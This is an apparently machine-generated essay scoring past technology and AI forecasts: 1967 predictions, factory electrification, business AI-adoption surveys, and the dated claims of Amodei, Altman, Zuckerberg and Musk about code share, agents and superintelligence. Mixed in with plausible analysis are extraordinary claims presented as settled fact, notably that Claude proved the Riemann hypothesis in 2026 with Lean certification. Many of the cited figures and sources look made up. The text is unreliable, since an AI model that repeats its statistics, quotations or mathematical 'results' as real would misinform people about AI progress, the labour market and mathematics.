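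Albright had eight experts rate each forecast independently, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). The experts gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives. They judged about 45 percent of the list accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident about the list, even though part of it was excellent.

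Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. A forecaster could extend those trends, much as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings, but hibernation had no such trend.

Other reviews are less encouraging. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 38 or 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 percent of longer ones. Part of the difference comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the lead time on either side of the predicted year (a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3), so a technology that arrived in half the predicted time counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if the technology existed by 2020, even if it arrived early.

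Their test was lenient in other ways. A technology passed if any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had bought it in quantity. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies the forecasters had failed to mention. Two other choices made the test harder to pass. They removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned some careful statements into firm predictions, and their judges ruled about two years before the deadline.

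Even with these allowances, the two lists are good evidence against applying the same discount to every technology forecast. Doubling all the lead times in *The Year 2000* would have moved the forecast for widespread business use of computers to about 2033. It would have improved some of the forecasts about medicine and defence, but made many of the computing forecasts, which were the most useful part of the book, less accurate.

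Readers could make a similar mistake with the corporate forecasts. Both lists consist mainly of claims about what a technology would be able to do. Discounting TuSimple's test-run forecast because its launch failed, for example, would have been wrong. The good record of computing forecasts is a reason to take a measurable claim about software more seriously, but it doesn't make a forecast of job losses from the same software any more reliable.

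## Why the forecasts missed, and which causes apply to AI

The record of past forecasts helps in judging AI only if the causes that delayed the trucks and made job cuts smaller than predicted can also affect AI. Some clearly can, but others depended on limits that AI may not share.

### Forecasts that bring in money

Executives benefit when people believe their forecasts, which can lead to *strategic misrepresentation*. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) defines this as deliberately and systematically distorting information for strategic purposes, such as winning funds. An honest optimist can make the same forecast and believe it. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why the cost estimates on his projects were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

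Most of the evidence comes from large construction projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes and made better estimates over time. The estimates did not improve, and forecasters and managers in a British and an American study talked about misrepresentation. Kahneman and Lovallo objected that experts often fail to learn. The finance chiefs who kept giving overly narrow ranges for the stock market support that objection, since they had nothing to gain from being wrong. After long discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both causes operate and that misrepresentation tends to dominate when the stakes and the pressure are high.

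Forecasts can also be too early when nobody is lying or unusually optimistic. Suppose ten founders give honest estimates, ranging from three to twelve years, of how long a driverless truck will take. If investors fund the three with the shortest estimates, the public hears only from those three.

All of this applies to the heads of AI companies, who need enormous amounts of capital. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that worldwide AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Companies that spend so much presumably believe much of what they predict, which is evidence against simple deception but not against optimism. The distinction matters less to someone correcting the forecast because, as *From Nobel Prize to project management* points out, using a reference class bypasses both problems by starting from the actual outcomes of comparable cases.

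Employers may also prefer to blame layoffs on AI instead of weak sales. According to Lichtenberg, employers attributed 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. A 97 percent drop in five months is too large to reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace people, so the monthly count is a poor measure of automation. A few large announcements may explain the peak, or employers may have become less inclined to cite AI.

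### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an AI agent processes an invoice in ten steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, it processes about 60 percent of invoices correctly (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To get 95 percent of invoices right, it would need to succeed at about 99.5 percent of the steps.

The amount of work left for people depends on whether they know which invoices are wrong. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process an invoice by hand and three minutes to check one. A hundred invoices would take 1,000 minutes without the agent.

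| Success per step | Invoices right | Clerk checks every invoice | Agent reliably flags its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 of 100 | 700 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 99% | 90 of 100 | 400 minutes | 100 minutes |

An agent that gets 60 percent of invoices right may save only 30 percent of the clerk's time. This helps explain why developers of self-driving trucks and RPA software could automate most of a job and still need a person to do it.

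The same arithmetic can make progress seem sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent looks like a minor gain in a test of single steps, but it increases the number of correct invoices by half. An agent with a 95 percent success rate can also check its own work. If it catches four-fifths of its errors and redoes those steps at the same success rate, it gets about 89 percent of invoices right.

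This cause still applies to AI in late 2026, but more to some tasks than to others. A programmer can run tests on code an agent has written and discard what fails. A wrong payment may go unnoticed until the supplier complains, and a self-driving truck may have no chance to correct a mistake.

### Electric motors in old factories

In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

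In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without shafts, the factory could occupy a lighter, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others. But these gains usually required a new factory, and replacing one that still worked was not profitable.

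Manufacturing productivity, measured against both labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Someone who predicted in 1900 that electricity would soon transform factories would have been right about the transformation but about twenty years too early.

Besides factory layout, the timing of electrification depended on two economic changes that nobody could have predicted by studying the motor. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration made labour more expensive, which gave owners another reason to modernise.

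Many companies now seem to be adding AI to old ways of working, much as factory owners added motors to old shafts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 80 percent of those who used AI in their jobs thought it had made them more productive. Yet only 37 percent of respondents reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the 6 percent who reported the largest benefits said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with only a quarter of the others.

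The comparison relies on 92 people judging their own employers' success, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation, but it still fits the history of the motor. The wait should be much shorter for AI, though, because a company can redesign how it pays invoices without building new offices.

### When cheaper work means more work

If software halves the hours needed for a task, employment falls by half only if customers order the same amount as before. The response depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If labour is the only cost, customers receive the whole saving and the elasticity is constant, then:

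jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = *h*^(1 − *e*)

Here *h* is the hours now needed per task as a share of the old hours, and *e* is the elasticity. When *h* is 0.5, the number of jobs falls by 29 percent if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 41 percent if *e* is 1.5. Payroll probably has a low elasticity, because employers don't need more payslips when payslips become cheaper to produce. Software may have a high one, because many companies want programs they could never afford to commission.

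Demand for AI itself is growing as its price falls. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the number of tokens used (the small units of text in which developers measure AI use) has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents.

Extra demand protects jobs only while people do part of the extra work. In the formula, each new order still needs *h* hours of someone's time. If an AI system can do the whole task, more orders create no work for people in that occupation. Demand could therefore protect programmers' jobs for years and then stop protecting them quite quickly.

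New work may also appear elsewhere. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the normal trend. The bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. This comparison may overstate AI's benefit to workers, because the layoff count excludes vacancies that employers never filled and the construction work will end.

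### Law, liability and customers

The law may not allow even a reliable system to sign an audit or prescribe a drug. Where the law does allow automation, an employer may still keep a person to approve decisions, because the employer has to pay for serious mistakes. A supplier's caution can also delay a launch that regulators permit, as when Paccar requested observers in Aurora's trucks.

Changes in the law can also speed up the adoption of a technology. David and Wright note that American electrification accelerated after political changes let power companies largely escape regulation by town governments.

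Regulation has not kept AI out of health care. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts Census Bureau data, shows that 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses were using AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. But a clinic can use AI to draft letters and still need as many doctors, so law and liability are more likely to delay the workforce changes executives predict than the adoption they predict.

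Customer resistance is harder to separate from bad technology. In the call-centre record, many customers who contacted an agent had already tried self-service and failed. Better self-service would satisfy some of them, though others would still prefer a person.

### How far businesses had got by late 2026

Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 percent of American business establishments were using AI, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives figures for a year earlier from Gallup, which surveys employees instead.

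| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | 17.3% in November 2025 | 25.0%, reported in December 2026 |
| US employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 10% in August 2025 | 16% in August 2026 |
| US employees using AI a few times a week or more (Gallup) | 23% | 32% |
| US employees using AI a few times a year or more (Gallup) | 45% | 53% |
| Respondents reporting any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | About 37% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 |

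Daily use grew by 60 percent in a year, but five in six employees still did not use AI every day. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a separate May 2026 survey in which 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs. Workers spent an estimated 6.3 percent of all working hours using it, which saved 2.2 percent of working hours.

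The Census figure is low partly because it includes many tiny businesses. Willison calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October, compared with 23.3 percent of firms with one to four. He also found that the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025 from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so older figures are not comparable. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has called AI "Super Intelligence", which may affect the newest figure.

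Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that such estimates come from customers of Ramp, a payments company. It adds that McKinsey found nearly nine in ten organisations using AI, in a survey where over a third of respondents work for very large organisations. A prediction that "most companies" would use AI by 2026 could therefore be right or wrong depending on the source.

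Businesses have recently underestimated their own AI adoption. The latest Census figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, a magnitude ratio of about 1.1. But their forecasts of job cuts were much too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026, a ratio of 0.44. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern.

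Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees at such firms expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The reduction the executives expected is tiny compared with the predictions of some AI leaders.

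### What is different about AI

AI is software, so a supplier can offer a new model to millions of users without building a fleet. RPA was software too, but it spread slowly within companies because each robot needed instructions for every variation of a task. An AI agent can follow instructions in ordinary language and handle some variations that nobody described, which removes part of that obstacle. A company still has to give the agent access to its records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

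AI is also general. A better AI model can help both a programmer and an accountant, while better truck brakes do little for a payroll department. Electricity was also general, but it spread slowly. David and Wright write that such *general purpose technologies* depend heavily on other inventions and changes around them. Their history suggests that a general technology can, after a long wait, rapidly change almost every industry at once.

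A company that connects its systems to an AI model this year can often switch to a better one next year with little extra work. In the invoice example, such a switch could raise the success rate from 60 to 90 percent without anyone redesigning the process. A forecaster who measured only the first version would underestimate AI's effect. Rapid improvement can also delay adoption, because some buyers will wait for the next model.

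AI now does part of its developers' own research, which self-driving trucks did not. If this speeds up AI development, even forecasts that extrapolate from past progress could prove too cautious. But developers still need computing power and time for experiments, and faster research does not make hospitals or insurers reorganise any sooner.

### Does AI belong with the earlier waves?

Much of the case for using the old record does not depend on how capable AI is. Employers still have old systems and legal duties, and customers may still respond to lower prices by ordering more. The McKinsey respondents overestimated job cuts in 2025 even though they were forecasting only a year ahead for organisations they knew. This case covers workforce claims, adoption claims about how much work AI will do, and launch claims for products whose mistakes could be dangerous or expensive.

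The causes of past delays may apply less to AI, because it can increasingly handle the exceptions that earlier technologies left to people. It can also write the software that connects old systems, so it may shorten the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electric motors. New companies can avoid much of that work by designing their operations around AI from the start. If an employer could hire an AI agent as easily as a remote contractor, with an email account and a manager, the analogy with factories would largely fail.

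That argument is most convincing for capability claims, for launches of software that an AI company controls, and for adoption claims that count any use at all. The old record gives little reason to discount measurable capability claims, since the only one scored in the four waves came true on time. The argument would also apply to workforce claims if AI could reliably do whole jobs, but employment figures so far don't show AI doing that on a large scale.

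Those figures could be misleading when the economy is growing. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A small effect during years of growth could therefore precede a large one in a recession.

Rejecting the old record would leave fewer similar cases for judging AI leaders' dates, which would justify considering a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, but would not make the leaders' own dates more accurate. The next useful test of workforce forecasts comes in mid-2027. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. If about that many report cuts in mid-2027, employers will have stopped overestimating the effect, and the old record will be a weaker guide to their forecasts.

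## AI leaders' dated claims so far, beside outside forecasts

Some of the dates AI leaders gave have already passed, so we can start checking their forecasts. The best-documented is Dario Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would write. It came true at his own company about a year late and has not yet come true across the industry.

### Ninety percent of the code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs. He said "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was less sure about the next step, saying AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge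 whether its design was secure.

Amodei's adoption claim has a date and a quantity, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it that week as 90 percent of all the code produced, and most listeners probably understood it that way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the claim in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using the interpretation more favourable to Amodei and counting only Anthropic's own code.

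Nobody measures the share of all code that AI writes. When the six months ended, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* could cite only scattered company figures, and newer figures are scattered too.

| Whose code | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| Google, new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Programmers surveyed by Sonar | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI "significantly assisted" |
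| Python functions on GitHub, United States | Study published January 2026 | 29% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Programmers surveyed by JetBrains | 2026 | 47% |

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) is the source for the Google figures, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) is the source for the Sonar survey. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports the GitHub study, and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports the JetBrains survey. Sonar and JetBrains relied on programmers' own estimates, and both companies sell tools to programmers.

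If Sonar's 42 percent is roughly right for September 2025, the forecast's magnitude ratio is about 0.5 for all code. That ratio is generous because Sonar's figure includes code that AI only helped with. The forecast was still unfulfilled in early December 2026, nearly 21 months after Amodei made it, so the slip ratio is at least 3.5 when measured against the full six months he allowed.

### Anthropic's own code

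The record for Anthropic alone is much better, because the company has published figures.

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Anthropic's share prospectus |

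The first and fourth rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and count merged code, meaning code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. The last row comes from Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which reports on an updated prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The prospectus refers to code "contributions", which may not be exactly the same measure. The prospectus should be more reliable than a remark on stage, because a company can be sued over false statements in one.

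Anthropic is unlikely to have written "more than 80%" in May if the share had already passed 90 percent, so the share probably passed that level between June and September 2026. That is 15 to 19 months after the forecast, a delay of nine months to a year and a slip ratio between 2.5 and 3.1. A programmer who heard "three to six months" and allowed a year and a half would have been about right.

The forecast was also bolder than it sounds, because AI was writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code at the time. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had come out only two weeks earlier. Amodei predicted a rise of nearly 90 percentage points in six months. Redwood estimated that a little over half of that rise had happened after seven months.

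A looser definition makes the forecast look better. Redwood Research thought AI's share in October 2025 was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if all useful code counted, including scripts that an engineer runs once and throws away. By mid-2026 Anthropic's leaders put that broader share above 90 percent, according to The Decoder. On this definition the slip ratio could be from about 1 to 2.5. But programmers don't usually count throwaway scripts when they say how much code they have written.

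### How Amodei defended it

Amodei claimed success before the figures supported it. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the 90 percent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research, which had talked privately with Anthropic employees, concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Redwood criticised Amodei less for making a bold forecast than for not admitting that it had been wrong.

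In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Anthropic's figure for May suggests that the claim was premature for the company as a whole.

Engineers made even stronger claims that January. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that AI had produced all of his code for over two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher said they had stopped writing code too. When Nolan asked Anthropic, a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent. Both engineers were probably accurate about their own work, but people who post about a new tool are seldom typical of their colleagues. Someone scoring the forecast from those posts would have counted it as correct at least five months too soon.

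The doubters have mixed records too. Arvind Krishna of IBM said in March 2025 that AI would write more like 20 to 30 percent of code. His estimate was closer than Amodei's for the first six months, but the surveys suggest the true share has since gone well past it. Krishna gave no date, so his estimate has no formal score. Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent between 9 and 15 months after the forecast. That estimate was much better than Amodei's, though probably also a little early.

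Amodei's claim that in twelve months we "may" be in a world where AI writes "essentially all" code came due in March 2026. Many reports dropped the "may", but anyone scoring the claim should note it. Even at Anthropic, AI's share of the code was not "essentially all" two months after the deadline.

### What a share of code leaves out

Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers. He called the share of code that AI writes "a very weak criterion" and distinguished it from the share of whole engineering tasks that AI completes, and from the demand for engineers. The distinction is correct. If an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day and an AI agent adds 900 more, AI writes 90 percent of the code, but the engineer still writes as much as before.

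Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. If that share applied to the typical engineer, the code they wrote themselves could have been as much as 1.6 times the 2024 daily amount (0.2 × 8). The figure was probably lower, since some employees say they no longer write code at all, but the rise in AI's share could still have come entirely from extra code.

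Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company thought the true effect was somewhat smaller. Redwood had guessed in 2025 that even a 90 percent share would less than double engineers' productivity.

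The prospectus gives a larger increase for July to September 2026, to more than 45 times the 2024 volume per engineer. The jump from 8 times to more than 45 times in one quarter may be partly due to a difference in counting, because the earlier figure describes a typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents could raise.

Amodei has since made a more demanding forecast. According to Nolan, he predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. This forecast will be harder to score because someone will have to list what software engineers do.

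### Altman's agents and Zuckerberg's engineer

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies did use agents in 2025, mostly to write code. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer began to climb that year after four flat years. The forecast was on time if a few software companies are enough to fulfil it, but it fails if Altman meant companies in general, since the employer surveys showed little change at most of them. The word "first" favours the narrower reading, though it also makes the forecast easy to fulfil.

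On a call with investors the same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that 2025 would be the year of an AI engineering agent with "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" (quoted in Fore). This is a claim about capability, and whether it came true depends on which part of an engineer's job one tests.

By the end of 2025, the best models solved 81 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. A good mid-level engineer also has to handle problems that nobody has defined properly. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26 percent in late 2025. Zuckerberg was therefore about right on fixing defined faults, but if 76 percent is good enough, agents could do open-ended work about five months later than he forecast, a slip ratio of about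 1.4. Another Claude model judged those successes, so the exact percentages call for some caution, but the improvement is large.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk's forecasts of when AI will surpass people have moved later as each date approached. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year, or within two years. In September 2025 Fortune reported his date as 2026. His most recent forecast is that AI will surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

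Musk changed the wording along with the date, and surpassing everyone in every field is harder than surpassing one very clever person. There is no agreed test for either. If we read his newer date as an admission that the original event has not happened, the 2024 forecast has a slip ratio of at least 1.3, even allowing the full two years.

His record on self-driving cars is longer and easier to check. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Tesla missed that date. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a tiny fraction of that number and an employee in each passenger seat. By then the slip ratio for the 2019 forecast was already at least 3.6.

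These two forecasts are famous because they failed, so, like Lyft's, they shouldn't go into a pooled record. They are still relevant to judging Musk. He has repeatedly expected self-driving within a year or two and been wrong by several years, and he may be thinking about AI the same way. But software has progressed far faster since 2024 than cars did after 2016, so his AI dates could turn out much less wrong than his car dates.

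### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20 percent. This is the workforce claim that matters most to students, and its five-year window ends in May 2030.

White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. The study puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend and attributes the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs.

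That pattern partly fits Amodei's forecast, because if employers respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, beginners will suffer first and few layoffs will appear in the news. Nolan also reports that openings for entry-level software engineers have declined as AI has written more code, though she notes that there may be other causes.

The timing weakens that explanation. The decline began in spring 2023, almost two years before coding agents were on sale, when companies also faced higher interest rates and had just finished a hiring boom. The study describes AI as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. It covers white-collar jobs at every level, so it can't show how close entry-level job losses are to half.

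Amodei's claim has not been scored yet, but anyone who plans to score it should settle the definitions now. "Entry-level" could mean jobs that need no experience or jobs held by people under 25, and the two groups may shrink at different rates. "Half" could refer to the number of jobs in 2025 or to the number there would otherwise have been in 2030.

### The leaders' scores

Amodei's two forecasts about code count as one in any pooled result, because they extend the same trend.

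| Forecast | Kind of claim | Evidence about the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code within six months | Adoption | About 47 percent of all code in a 2026 survey; over 90 percent at Anthropic in September 2026 | Slip ratio at least 3.5 for all code, 2.5 to 3.1 for Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code within twelve months | Adoption | Over 80 percent at Anthropic in May 2026 | Slip ratio at least 1.7 for all code, at least 1.2 for Anthropic |
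| Altman, January 2025: first agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Adoption | Coding agents in use; little effect at most companies | Slip ratio about 1 on the generous reading |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: agent as good as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Capability | Strong on defined faults in 2025, on open-ended tasks by May 2026 | Slip ratio 1 to 1.4 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | Capability | No agreed test; Musk now names a later date | Slip ratio at least 1.3 |
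| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone in one to five years | Workforce | White-collar jobs down 700,000 since April 2023, cause unclear | Not yet due |

The most important forecasts also can't be judged yet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that AGI would start to emerge over the next five to ten years, so his earliest date is 2030, the same year as Altman's. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in two, three or perhaps four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. Unusually for an executive, he gave a probability, "maybe 70 or 80 percent". That is more useful than a date alone because it shows how likely he thinks he is to be wrong.

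Amodei also recalled predicting in about 2019 that AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people code within five years. If he did, he was right when few people agreed with him. His recollection can't be counted in the record without a source from the time, and this rule probably leaves out some correct predictions by AI leaders.

### Mathematics came decades early

Progress has also beaten expectations, most clearly in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with computer-checkable answers. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI. AI also settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician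 at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI researchers had not expected such a result so soon. In a 2016 survey, their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. In 2022, the median answer to the same question was 2037. If the Erdős result counts, the slip ratios are about 0.2 and 0.3. Moving these dates later to allow for delay would have made the forecasts less accurate, as it would have for the computing forecasts of 1967.

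### The researchers' surveys

Katja Grace ran both surveys, asking researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 352 experts' median dates from 2016 against progress by 2023. He found that six milestones had come early and six late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". AI was writing high school history essays in 2023, the year the experts had given.

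The even split partly reflects how Alexander counted. All six early milestones had a forecast date of 2026, so he was including early successes while other 2026 milestones were still pending. The experts had been too optimistic on the forecasts that had come due. Of the nine milestones with dates of 2022 or earlier, AI reached one on time and three up to a year late. It had not reached the other five by the time he checked, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

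Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022. This time nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. None could have been late by 2023, because the earliest date the new group gave was 2024. The nine early arrivals are more informative, because in eight cases the experts had thought AI had less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. They also expected AI to first win at poker in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019.

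Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for such a hard problem. If so, their dates would get later as time passed, and the median date did move three years later in the six years between the two surveys. Musk's forecasts show a similar pattern, but with dates only a year or two away. People who answer this way are also heavily influenced by a question's wording. The 2016 experts gave 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation.

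Practised forecasters seem to do better than chance on AI, though less well than on other subjects. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on 56 questions about AI. The margin was smaller than on the site's questions as a whole, perhaps only because the AI questions were harder.

### What outsiders expected of 2025

In a survey by AI Digest at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below divides the actual increase by the forecast increase, which is the stricter of the two ways to calculate a magnitude ratio.

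| What they forecast | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 | Ratio of increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
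| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and on balance slightly too cautious. This fits the older technology lists, in which measurable claims about computing did best. But some of the starting values were out of date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, which raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent. Measured from that score, the ratio for that test is only 0.6.

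The revenue result is more surprising. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error again came from the starting figure, because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

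They also underestimated some dangers. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated public concern, however. Some had expected job losses to push AI up the list of national worries, but that didn't happen in 2025.

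The comparison with AI leaders favors the forecasters. A median of 421 answers cancels out individual mistakes, whereas Amodei's forecast about code was one person's remark in a conversation. The forecasters also answered precisely defined questions, and a benchmark score is easier to extrapolate than the habits of the world's programmers. Respondents who thought machines would surpass people by 2030 did about as well as those who named later dates, so accuracy over the next year is weak evidence of accuracy over the next decade.

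### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, made many dated predictions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded them and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A constant pace of 65 percent corresponds to a slip ratio of 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65), which is better than most of the truck developers managed. If that pace had continued until December 2026, the world would now be roughly where the scenario placed it in May 2026.

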